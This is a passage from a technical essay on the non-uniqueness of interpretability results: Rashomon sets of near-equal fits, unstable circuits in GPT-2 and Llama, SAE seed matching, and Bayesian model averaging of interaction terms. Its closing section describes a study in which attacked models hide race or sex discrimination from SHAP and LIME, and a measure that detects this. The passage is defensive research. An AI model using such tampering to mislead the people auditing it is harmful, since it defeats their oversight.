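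| Tolerance, as a share of output variance | 10 real pairs | 120 real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 8.5 million |
| 0.3% | 11 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1% | 176 | 2.2 × 10³² |
| 3% | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ |

Many weak interactions therefore allow far more rival lists than a few strong ones.

A Rashomon set resembles a confidence region, but with a fixed ε it does not shrink towards a point as data accumulate, the way a confidence region does. This is because ε is the amount of accuracy the researcher would give up, not a measure of how uncertain the estimates are.

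The definition covers retrained networks, surrogate fits and circuits, with a different class and loss for each:

| Fits being compared | Class F | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained networks | all weights for one network design | error on the task |
| Surrogate fits of one network | regressions on its recorded outputs | error in predicting those outputs |
| Circuits of one network | subsets of its components or connections | difference between the circuit's output and the network's |

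### How a pair can be strong in one fit and absent from another

One cause is correlation between components. Suppose that a pair term A explains 2% of the output's variance, so its coefficient is 0.141, and that another term B has no effect of its own. If the two have a correlation of ρ, A's coefficient can move by as much as

√(ε / (1 − ρ²))

in either direction, provided the other coefficients adjust. With a tolerance of 0.5%, this gives:

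| Correlation between A and B | Lowest coefficient for A | Highest coefficient for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.212 |
| 0.9 | −0.021 | 0.304 |

When the terms are uncorrelated, all the fits that are almost equally good include an interaction for A. When the correlation is 0.9, one of these fits has an interaction for A that is twice the true value, while another has no interaction for A and a coefficient of 0.127 for B.

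Observed activations easily produce such stand-ins. If features j and k have a correlation of 0.9, feature i is independent of both, and all three are centered on their means, then the products ij and ik also have a correlation of 0.9. The proxy pairs that caused LENS to make errors in *Beyond Interaction Scores* arose from correlated inputs in this way. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) explains that adding redundant, informative features enlarges the Rashomon set. Adding irrelevant features mainly enlarges the class F, so a smaller share of its models performs well.

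Sparse features cause a related problem. If two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, both are active on only one token in 10,000. A fit that is wrong by 5 logits on those tokens, and right everywhere else, has a mean squared error only 0.0025 higher than a perfect fit. Natural text therefore hardly constrains the fit's predictions for when both features are active. In an on/off experiment, both features are on in a quarter of the patterns, and the same mistake raises the mean squared error by 6.25.

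Switching components on and off independently largely removes the first cause, correlated stand-ins, but not the second, too few measurements. In the example with 120 equal interactions, leaving out one pair raises the error by 0.025% of the output's variance. Even a researcher who knew all the coefficients exactly would measure that increase with a standard error of 0.028% when using 128 test patterns. It would take about 640 patterns for the increase to reach two standard errors.

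The third cause is real redundancy in the network, which adding more patterns cannot remove. If either of two components can produce the output alone, a circuit with only the first is exactly as faithful as one with only the second. If a computation has ten stages with two interchangeable components at each, choosing one component per stage gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest circuits, all equally faithful.

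A surrogate fit does not have this problem, provided it includes pair terms. For two interchangeable components coded as +1 and −1, the only exact fit is

Y = ¾ + ¼xᵢ + ¼xⱼ − ¼xᵢxⱼ

The negative pair term reflects the redundancy that makes the two circuits equally faithful. A researcher who finds several equally faithful circuits should therefore measure the interactions between the components that differ among them.

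### Ranges instead of single scores

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2019), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting a range of importance for each variable. The range, called model class reliance, runs from the variable's lowest to its highest importance among all well-performing models in a class chosen beforehand. Ewald and colleagues describe extensions that report the distribution of importance across these models, with confidence intervals.

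The same idea works for interactions. If the whole range lies well above zero, every good fit contains the interaction. If the range is narrow and around zero, no good fit contains a substantial interaction. A wide range that includes zero, like the earlier one from −0.021 to 0.304, leaves the interaction undecided at that tolerance.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, apply this to pairs and larger groups of input features. For a pair, they measure how much a model's loss rises when they replace the values of both features together, and subtract the rises from replacing each alone. They compare this score across models in a Rashomon set. In experiments on predicting reoffending and classifying images, the importance of interactions differed greatly between models of similar accuracy.

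Because this score uses the loss, it can be nonzero for a model that only adds its inputs. Suppose the true outcome is the sum of two features, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5, and the model adds them correctly. Under squared error, replacing either feature with unrelated values raises the loss by 2. Replacing both, independently of each other, raises it by 5. The score is 5 − (2 + 2) = 1, although the four-run contrast on the model's output is zero.

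The range also depends on how researchers search the set. Li and colleagues avoid retraining by putting a mask layer in front of a trained reference model and searching for masks that keep the loss within the tolerance. If the reference model is additive and the mask only rescales each input, every masked model is also additive, so the search would miss an equally accurate model that contains an interaction. In general, a sampled range can be narrower than the true range but never wider.

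*Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, by Li, Barnard and Deng, recommends returning a small subset of models with diverse attributions. This is sensible for finding the extremes. But because the models are chosen for diversity, the share of them that contain an interaction is weak evidence of its support, so weighting the fits needs a separate rule.

The choice of model class can also change the result. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares a Rashomon set of sparse decision trees with one that spans several kinds of model. One feature's importance was near zero or near one in most of the trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in much of the mixed set.

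In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) measured how disagreement grows as the tolerance rises from 1% to 25% of the best score. They used 28 data sets and two software packages, AutoGluon and H2O, that automatically train many kinds of model. For each set of models, they found the feature most often ranked among the most important, then recorded the share of models that ranked it lower.

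This share rose with the tolerance in both packages. AutoGluon produced larger sets, but its models mostly shared an important feature, while the models in H2O's smaller sets differed much more. The number of near-equivalent models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ.

The importance measure may explain part of the difference between the packages. Importance scores for H2O's neural networks were based on the networks' weights, whereas scores for most other models were based on shuffling a feature's values. As the tolerance rose from 1% to 15%, the share of neural networks in H2O's sets rose from 12.4% to 29.9%.

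### Circuits that change with the sample

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much a circuit changes when the analysis changes slightly. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B on indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and year completion. Their circuits are sets of edges, the connections between components.

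The edge scores came mainly from two fast approximations to patching. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activity by the gradient of the output. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. A selection rule then turns the average scores into a circuit.

Much of the instability comes from variation across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

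To compare circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. The third column converts the average index into the share of edges in common for two circuits of equal size:

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Edges in common | Mean circuit error |
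|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 72% | 0.440 |
| New data sets from the same generator | 0.790 | 88% | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 0.150 |

Circuits overlap less in their pairs of edges than in their individual edges. If two circuits share 72% of their edges, and the shared edges are spread evenly, only about 52% of the pairs of edges in one circuit also occur in the other.

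The three rows are hard to compare. Resampling with replacement imitates the variation between new samples of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar. The third row covers fewer tasks because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement.

The choice of method had an even larger effect. The table shows six of the seven analyses of the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The last column, calculated from the published sizes and Jaccard indices, gives the number of edges shared with the 28-edge circuit, which the researchers used as the reference:

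| Scoring method | How scores were combined | Replacement activity | Circuit error | Edges | Edges shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean | 0.19 | 28 | 28 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 16 | 16 |
| EAP | sum | corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 23 | 15 |
| Gradients at the two endpoints | sum | corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 16 | 13 |
| EAP-IG, activations | sum | corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 17 | 4 |
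| EAP-IG, inputs | median | corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 10 | 3 |

These six circuits form a Rashomon set with a tolerance of about 0.01 in measured error. Some differences between them are minor; for example, the first circuit contains all of the second. But the last two share only a few edges with the reference.

The near-identical errors may also mean that the error is insensitive to which edges a circuit contains. On indirect object identification, five circuits with 3 to 12 edges all had an error of 0.69, so they disagreed with the network on most prompts. Comparing these circuits with an empty one, and with random circuits of the same size, would show whether they explain anything.

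Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Their results are compatible with non-identifiability but don't establish it, because small samples and approximation errors also produce unstable circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. That index counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core could miss the threshold if many of its minor edges vary between resamples.

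### Separating noise from real differences between prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when new prompts are drawn from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is the change when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is the change in a circuit's score from prompt to prompt, which can leave a circuit with a good average score and very poor scores on individual prompts.

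To reduce resampling variance, they propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP). Both EAP-IG and CEAP move the input from corrupted to clean in K steps and record an edge's activity a and the gradient g at each step. Their scores are:

EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀)/K × Σ g_k

CEAP: Σ g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each gradient by how much the activity changes at that step. Suppose an edge's activity rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the steps and then stays at 1. The gradient is 3 during the rise and 1 afterwards. The edge changes the output by 3, which is CEAP's score, but EAP-IG averages the gradients and gives 2. EAP-IG would therefore wrongly rank this edge below a second edge that has a constant gradient and changes the output by 2.5.

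Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's scoring method ranks components correctly when their contributions to the output are additive, and that EAP-IG's method does not always do so. The proof therefore does not cover redundant or synergistic components.

They tested CEAP and EAP-IG on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, using three tasks. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits separately for each prompt template. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful. Some of the instability in earlier circuits therefore came from avoidable errors in scoring the edges.

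The variance from rephrasing prompts had a different source. When a separate circuit was found for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and on the other two tasks.

These circuits describe the network on different prompts, so they are not rival explanations of the same behaviour. Because averaging over templates can hide this, researchers should compare results across templates before treating two circuits as nearly equivalent.

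Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. The two groups in GPT-2 small suggest that many templates may instead share a small number of circuits. Training with sparse weights did not clearly merge the circuits for different templates. Their overlap with each other rose with sparsity, but on one task their overlap with circuits for other tasks rose by a similar amount.

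They consider sample-wise variance mostly harmless. Their measure is |1 − Q(circuit)/Q(network)|, where Q is the change in output between the corrupted and clean prompts. If the circuit's change differs from the network's by 0.2, the score is 0.4 when the network's change is 0.5, but 20 when it is 0.01. A few prompts that barely affect the network can therefore determine which circuits fall within a tolerance. Using the absolute difference in output would avoid this.

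### SAEs trained from different seeds

SAEs with almost identical reconstruction errors can contain different features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five SAEs from different seeds on the same layer of an image model in each of three settings. At layer 6 of the vision transformer DINOv2, all five left 10.4% to 10.5% of the variance in activations unexplained.

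The test of whether two features do the same thing has three steps:

1. Sample 128 features from each SAE and pair each one with its match in each of the other four, which gives 2,560 matched pairs. The matching is one-to-one and makes the features' directions agree as closely as possible overall.
2. Remove a feature and record the change δ in the model's output on held-out images. Separately, remove its match and record the change δ′.
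3. Divide the sum of ‖δ′ − δ‖² over the images by the sum of ‖δ‖². The matched pair passes if the result is at most 0.25.

A match whose effect has the right direction but only half the size scores exactly 0.25. The last column estimates how often both features of an interacting pair would carry over to another SAE, if the two passed independently:

| Setting | Features active per token | Matched pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs | Both features carry over |
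|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 | 1.4% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 | 17% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many SAE features | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 | 49% |

The matching matters, because none of the 4,608 pairs with randomly reassigned matches passed, and neither did any of the 3,200 pairs per setting that used an SAE with random directions. Raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share that passed from 7.5% to 16.3% in the first setting and from 61.1% to 74.9% in the third, but the order of the settings stayed the same. The SAEs with the most active features agreed least, but the settings also differed in layer, model or number of features, so the number of active features may not be the reason.

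Simple feature splitting explains few of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each feature's contribution with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE. This raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852.

Similar directions are not enough for a match, because two features can point the same way and be active on different parts of an image. A better check compares what the features add to the activations at the SAE's own layer:

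layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two features' directions, ρ is the cosine between their activities across the image parts, and r is the size of the second feature's activity relative to the first's. A rule that predicts a pass when this error is at most 0.25 misclassified 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the cosines of the features' directions and of their input weights misclassified 57 to 86. Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, but its advantage held on new images and on a second sample of features.

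Even if both features pass the matching test, their interaction may not carry over to the second SAE. A match that adds the right vector at half the original size has a layer error of 0.25, but halving both features' contributions can cut their interaction to a quarter of its size. A researcher therefore has to measure the interaction again in the second SAE.

Fixing the components before training would avoid the matching problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) does this with a layer of labelled concepts just before the model's output. The list of concepts is the same in every training run. Each logit is an exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so two concepts cannot interact on the logit scale at that layer. But the earlier layers, which determine how active each concept is, can still contain interactions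 that differ between runs.

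## Whether averaging over many fits should replace the single best explanation

When several fits predict a network's output almost equally well, a researcher can keep all of them instead of choosing one. Model averaging gives each fit a weight and combines their predictions. It also gives every interaction an inclusion probability, which is the total weight of the fits that contain it.

### Weights and inclusion probabilities

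In Bayesian model averaging, the weight of a fit is the probability that it is the right one, given the data. The calculation starts from a prior P(Mⱼ), the probability that the researcher gives fit j before seeing the data. The other ingredient is the marginal likelihood p(y | Mⱼ), the probability of the recorded outputs y under that fit, averaged over the values its coefficients might take. The weight is

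wⱼ = P(Mⱼ) p(y | Mⱼ) / Σ P(Mᵢ) p(y | Mᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the fits under consideration.

The marginal likelihood, p(y | Mⱼ), is usually hard to calculate, so many researchers approximate it with the BIC. As *Effects of interviewers on response to income and wealth items* (2026) explains, it is roughly exp(−BICⱼ/2) when the priors on the coefficients are vague. If all fits have the same prior probability, a fit whose BIC is d points above the best fit's has exp(−d/2) times the best fit's weight.

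Suppose three fits to 256 on/off patterns have the same main effects. One also includes the interaction A×B, one includes A×C, and one includes both. A fit with neither interaction does so badly that its weight in the average is negligible.

| | BIC | BIC weight | Akaike weight | Weight after Occam's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with A×B | 100 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Fit with A×C | 101 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
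| Fit with both | 102 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Inclusion probability of A×B | | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Inclusion probability of A×C | | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

With BIC weights, neither pair would pass a cutoff of 0.9. Yet A interacts with B or C in every fit, so the probability that at least one of the two interactions exists is 1. The individual inclusion probabilities do not show this, but the joint inclusion probability, the total weight of the fits that contain both pairs, hints at it. It is 0.19, whereas two independent pairs with the same inclusion probabilities would appear together with probability 0.34. The lower value means that each pair can substitute for the other. *Methods and Tools for Bayesian Variable Selection and Model Averaging* (2016) reviews software, some of which also reports joint inclusion probabilities.

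Akaike weights use AIC in place of BIC. With 256 patterns, the penalty for an extra coefficient is 2 points under AIC and 5.5 under BIC, so switching to AIC moves the fit with both interactions from last place to first. Occam's window drops fits with, for example, less than a twentieth of the best fit's weight, which is a gap of 6 BIC points. Its stricter form also drops any fit that gains weight when a term is removed, including the fit with both interactions.

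A researcher who wants one list can use the median probability model, which contains every term with an inclusion probability of at least ½. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, note that this model often predicts better than the single most probable fit. Here the median probability model contains only A×B under BIC weights and both pairs under Akaike weights.

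Using the BIC also involves an implicit choice of prior. According to *Model Selection versus Model Averaging in Dose Finding Studies* (2015), the BIC keeps only the penalty terms that grow without limit as data accumulate, so the prior on the coefficients drops out. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that the weights are usually quite sensitive to prior assumptions and that more data do not remove this sensitivity. If a researcher's prior allowed coefficients ten times as large, the weight of the fit with both interactions would fall by a factor of about ten relative to the other two fits, and the inclusion probability of A×C would fall from 0.49 to 0.39.

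### Averaging does not correct for the number of pairs

The 120 candidate pairs of the running example allow 2¹²⁰ fits, about 10³⁶. Giving every fit the same prior probability means giving each pair a prior probability of ½ of interacting, although it looks neutral. The expected number of interactions is then 60, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so before running the network the researcher would be almost certain that between 45 and 75 pairs interact.

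Scott and Berger explain why this prior does not control false positives. The marginal likelihood penalises extra terms, but the comparison between two given fits stays the same however many other pairs the researcher tries. With uncorrelated on/off terms, a prior of ½ and the BIC approximation, the odds that a pair belongs in the fit are

exp(z²/2) / √n

where z is the pair's estimate divided by its standard error. With 256 patterns the inclusion probability passes ½ when z exceeds 2.35 in size, which is exactly the BIC entry rule from stepwise selection. Both methods therefore admit about two false pairs when none of the 120 interacts.

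The remedy is to treat the share of pairs that interact as unknown and let the data inform it. With a uniform prior on that share, a fit with k of the m pairs has prior probability

1 / ((m + 1) × number of fits with k pairs)

All sizes from 0 to 120 are then equally likely. The expected number of interactions is still 60, and each pair still has a prior probability of ½. But the prior is now spread over the whole range, so the data can move it. The table shows what it takes for one more pair to raise a fit's weight, with 256 patterns:

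| Pairs already in the fit | Prior odds against one more | Standard errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 to 1 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 11 to 1 | 3.2 |
| 29 | 3 to 1 | 2.8 |
| 59 | about even | 2.4 |

Adding the first pair to the fit requires slightly more evidence than the 3.5 standard errors Bonferroni requires. The requirement relaxes as more pairs enter the fit, much as the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff does. In a pool of 10,296 pairs, the odds against the first would be 10,296 to 1.

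Scott and Berger compared the two priors on simulated data with 10 real variables and a growing number of irrelevant ones. The counts are of variables with an inclusion probability of at least ½:

| Irrelevant variables | Real found, prior of ½ | False, prior of ½ | Real found, learned share | False, learned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 40 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
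| 90 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The prior with a learned share kept false positives near zero among 90 irrelevant variables, but it missed three of the seven real variables that the other prior found. Corrections for multiple comparisons usually miss some real effects.

Scott and Berger also reanalysed data on ozone near Los Angeles, with 10 atmospheric variables, their squares and their 45 pairwise products. Learning the share lowered the inclusion probability of one product from 0.48 to 0.16 and of another from 0.43 to 0.25. They describe every term as less impressive after the adjustment, but in their figures the strongest product rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The products and squares are correlated, so this product may have gained probability that other terms lost.

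A shortcut is to estimate the share by maximum likelihood and then treat it as known, but Scott and Berger prove that this can fail badly. If the fit with no terms has the largest marginal likelihood, even by a tiny margin, the estimated share is zero and that fit gets all the weight.

If the prior and the fits are adequate, inclusion probabilities also give the expected share of false pairs in a list, which is the average of one minus each pair's inclusion probability. This share is 5% for ten pairs at 0.95 and 40% for ten pairs at 0.6, even though the median probability model would include all ten in either case.

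### The argument for averaging

The argument for averaging has three premises: choosing one fit hides the uncertainty about which fit is right, the choice is arbitrary when scores are nearly tied, and averages predict better than single fits.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Steel points out that analysts who use selection methods draw conclusions as if the chosen model had generated the data, so they ignore what the other models imply. He cites an analysis of capital punishment that compared 20 defensible models, whose estimates of the net number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9. A paper that reported only one of the 20 could have supported either side of the debate. The mean would also hide the disagreement unless the paper reported the spread with it. The premise therefore supports reporting more than one fit, and averaging is only one way to do that.

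The choice between near-tied fits is arbitrary in the example above, where BICs of 100 and 101 mean odds of only 1.6 to 1. Another sample of on/off patterns could easily reverse their order. But a researcher who can still run the network can often break the tie by collecting more data.

That averages predict better is partly a matter of arithmetic. For squared error,

error of the average = average error − average squared distance of the fits from their average

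so the average is at least as accurate as a typical member, though not necessarily as accurate as the best one. In practice it often beats the best one as well. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), networks predicted how authentic people would judge an image to be. The mean prediction of 60 pruned networks was more accurate than that of any single model. Explaining one image with the ensemble took several hours, however, because the method had to test every masked version of the image on all 60.

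The third premise is the weakest for this topic, because a surrogate fit, or an average of such fits, can predict well even if its interactions are false.

### When every fit is wrong

*bayesics* (2026), which describes software for Bayesian analysis, defines the weights as the probabilities that the models are correct. This definition is hard to apply to surrogate fits, because a fit with only main effects and pairwise interactions is never exactly correct if the network also has interactions of three or more components.

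Steel considers it realistic in economics to assume that every candidate model is wrong. He treats the prior as a belief about which models would be useful approximations of reality, and he reports results in which averaging improves predictions even under this assumption. However, the weights can still favor some models far more strongly than the evidence justifies.

Suppose a network has two interactions, A×B and A×C, which explain 2.1% and 2.0% of the output's variance. A researcher considers only fits with a single interaction. The fit with A×B leaves 4.0% unexplained and the fit with A×C leaves 4.1%. With 256 patterns, the BIC weight of the first fit is about 24 times that of the second. With 2,560 patterns and the same errors, it is more than 10¹³ times as large. The inclusion probability of A×C would be practically zero, even though A×C is real and almost as strong as A×B.

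Stacking avoids this failure. The researcher fits each model to part of the data, predicts the rest, and chooses the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate. In this example the weights would be close to 0.51 and 0.49, and the combination would leave 3.0% unexplained. But stacking weights are not probabilities that an interaction exists, because a fit with a false interaction gets weight whenever it improves the combined prediction. The weight can also be split in any proportion between two fits that make the same predictions.

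### Coefficients that change meaning

Cade objected in 2015 to averaging regression coefficients across models, because a coefficient can measure different things in different models. Steel's formula for an averaged quantity similarly requires the quantity to have the same interpretation in every model.

The objection applies to the first example if the terms A×B and A×C have a correlation of 0.9. These coefficients are compatible with the three BIC values:

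| Fit | Weight | Coefficient of A×B | Coefficient of A×C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A×B | 0.51 | 0.179 | absent |
| A×C | 0.31 | absent | 0.178 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.100 | 0.088 |
| Average, with absent terms as 0 | | 0.109 | 0.071 |

When a fit leaves out A×C, the coefficient of A×B includes nine tenths of A×C's effect and becomes 0.100 + 0.9 × 0.088 = 0.179. The average of 0.109 mixes this combined effect with A×B's separate effect.

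Coding can cause the same trouble for main effects. Suppose two components are coded 1 for on and 0 for off, and the output is 1 if either is on and 0 otherwise. In a fit without the interaction, each main effect is ½, which is the loss from switching that component off, averaged over the other component being on and off. In a fit with the interaction, each main effect is 1, which is the loss when the other component is already off. Averaging the two fits equally gives ¾, which is neither of these losses. With +1 and −1 coding, each main effect coefficient is ¼ in both fits.

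Cade's objection therefore largely doesn't apply to a balanced on/off experiment with that coding, because the terms are almost uncorrelated and their coefficients hardly change from fit to fit. For regressions on natural activations, averaging the predictions is safer than averaging the coefficients, since every fit predicts the same output.

Averaging also splits the inclusion probability among correlated terms. If every good fit contains exactly one of three interchangeable pair terms, each term has an inclusion probability of about ⅓. The median probability model, which keeps only terms with a probability of at least ½, then omits all three. The researcher can avoid overlooking the group by also reporting the probability that the fit contains at least one of them.

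### One network has one answer

A more basic objection is that the average describes uncertainty about the network rather than the network itself. For a given way of measuring it, each pair in a trained network has only one average contrast, so an inclusion probability of 0.69 reflects how uncertain the recordings leave us about whether A and B interact. It does not mean that they interact 69% of the time or in 69% of the network.

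If that is right, more recordings should push the probability towards 0 or 1, and they do. The table uses the formula above with a prior of ½. The real pair's estimate is two standard errors at 256 patterns and, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the number of patterns. The null pair's estimate is of typical size.

| Patterns | Inclusion probability, real pair | Inclusion probability, null pair |
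|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With 16 SAE features, a researcher could run all 65,536 on/off patterns for a prompt, leaving no competing fits to average. Averaging is therefore a temporary measure for surrogate fits, useful when each run takes a lot of compute or when there are too many components to test every pattern.

With enough patterns, inclusion probabilities approach 1 even for negligible contrasts, a drawback they share with tests against exactly zero. A researcher who has set a margin ε should instead calculate the probability that the contrast exceeds ε, again averaged over the fits.

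Averaging suits circuits less well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can reproduce one network's behaviour, that one circuit can have several interpretations, and that one algorithm can match different parts of the network's activations. More data would not single out one explanation in such cases. If two circuits are equally faithful because their heads are redundant, giving each a weight of ½ wrongly suggests that only one of them can be right, so the researcher should report the redundancy instead.

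### Inclusion frequencies for circuits

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, applies a form of inclusion probability inside a single network. The method starts from an attribution graph for one prompt, in which the nodes are learned features and the edges are the direct effects between them. It has three steps:

1. Prune the graph under several settings, each with one threshold for nodes and one for edges.
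2. Give each edge a score equal to the share of settings under which it survives.
3. Keep the edges that survive every time as the consensus circuit, and list those that survive at least half the time as alternatives.

If each pruned graph contained the next, the consensus would be the smallest graph. Parekh avoids this nesting by combining strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds, and vice versa.

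On Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B, the consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs. With nine settings, they retained about 81% and 89% of the total edge weight. In a patching test on 20 prompts, copying the activity of the consensus nodes from another prompt moved the output 57% as far towards that prompt's answer as copying all the nodes in the union. Copying the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far.

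Parekh compares the scores to posterior inclusion probabilities but says the scores lack the same formal guarantees. The scores are weaker evidence than the comparison suggests, because only the threshold varies while the prompt, network and measured effects stay the same. An edge with a large effect will survive most thresholds almost by construction. In a grid of 25 settings, the edges that always survived had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived once. In a smaller test, the rank correlation between an edge's score and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29. The score is useful for checking whether an edge depends on an arbitrary threshold, but it does not account for sampling error or measure whether two features interact.

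### Averaging over retrained networks

Averaging over networks trained from different seeds estimates how often the training procedure produces a network in which a given pair of features interacts, not whether the pair interacts in a particular network. Each network may have a different set of interactions, so this share can stay at 0.69 rather than approach 0 or 1, however many networks the researcher trains.

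Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues for combining a whole set of explanations into one. He defines a faithful explanation as one that is close to the true relationships in the data. This differs from the usual aim in interpretability, which is to be true to one network, and his introductory example shows why the difference matters. He generated credit scores from a formula in which four features have separate effects, and trained five kinds of model. He then applied SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the input features. The true formula gives the features scores between 24 and 37.5. The table shows how far each model's scores were from the true ones, and the last row does the same for the mean of the five models:

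| | History | Inquiries | Delinquencies | Utilisation | Total, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −1.65 | −1.70 | −1.60 | −1.00 | 5.95 |
| Support vector machine | −3.55 | −1.90 | −1.10 | −2.30 | 8.85 |
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.20 | 3.55 |
| Convolutional network | +4.15 | +0.30 | +1.40 | −2.40 | 8.25 |
| Recurrent network | +0.15 | +4.30 | −1.90 | −1.30 | 7.65 |
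| Mean of the five | −0.33 | 0.00 | −0.76 | −1.64 | 2.73 |

The mean has a smaller total error over the four features, measured against the true formula, than any single model, so averaging improves a claim about the data. But the mean understates the role of inquiries in the recurrent network by 4.3 points, which makes a claim about that model less accurate.

An average can also match none of the networks it was computed from. If half of the retrained networks contain a backup head and have a contrast of −0.4 logits, and the other half have a contrast of 0, the mean is −0.2. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes an ensemble trained on the Framingham heart data in which one member ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important predictors, while some others ranked them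 at the bottom. Such a split would be visible in a histogram of the contrasts or rankings but not in their mean.

Averaging makes the scores more stable. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) combined seven data seeds with seven model seeds, using input features with a correlation of 0.9. For a single boosted model, the model seed accounted for more of the variation in SHAP scores than the data seed did. After averaging over independently trained models, the model seed accounted for 16% of the variation and the data seed for 74%.

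This stability can mean leaving some features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states a theorem that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. In a balanced ensemble, each of the correlated features dominates in the same number of models, so their averages are equal and the features are tied. For interactions, the corresponding report would be that A interacts with B or C, and that which one depends on training.

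Researchers who average over networks must also decide whether to average the scores or to score the averaged model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) points out that the two generally differ for importance scores based on a loss. Averaging the scores reduces their variance but keeps the errors that come from each network's imperfect fit. For example, suppose two features are identical with variance 1, and one model uses the first feature while another uses the second. Replacing the first feature with unrelated values raises the squared error by 2 in one model and 0 in the other, so the average score is 1. The averaged model gives each feature half the weight, so its score is 0.5.

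The four-run contrast avoids this problem because it only adds and subtracts outputs. The contrast of the averaged model therefore equals the average of the contrasts, provided the researcher averages outputs on the scale the contrast uses. The researcher also has to match components across the networks, which is the harder requirement for heads and SAE features.

### Explanations that tell models apart

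Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that when models make similar predictions by different mechanisms, their explanations should differ, so that a user can choose the model with the acceptable mechanism. They call this principle model relativism. If nine of ten equally accurate lending models ignore an applicant's sex and the tenth relies on it, an average over all ten shows a small influence of sex, which would mislead a bank that deploys the tenth model.

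The researchers tested whether measures of explanation quality can detect deliberate deception. Their models discriminated by race or sex, but an attacker had altered them so that SHAP, or a similar method called LIME, would name a harmless feature instead. The researchers' own measure, AXE, checks how well the features named in an explanation predict the model's output, using only real data points. It scored the correct explanation above the false ones for all 10 models. Of two measures based on perturbing the inputs, one failed to do this for three models and the other for seven.

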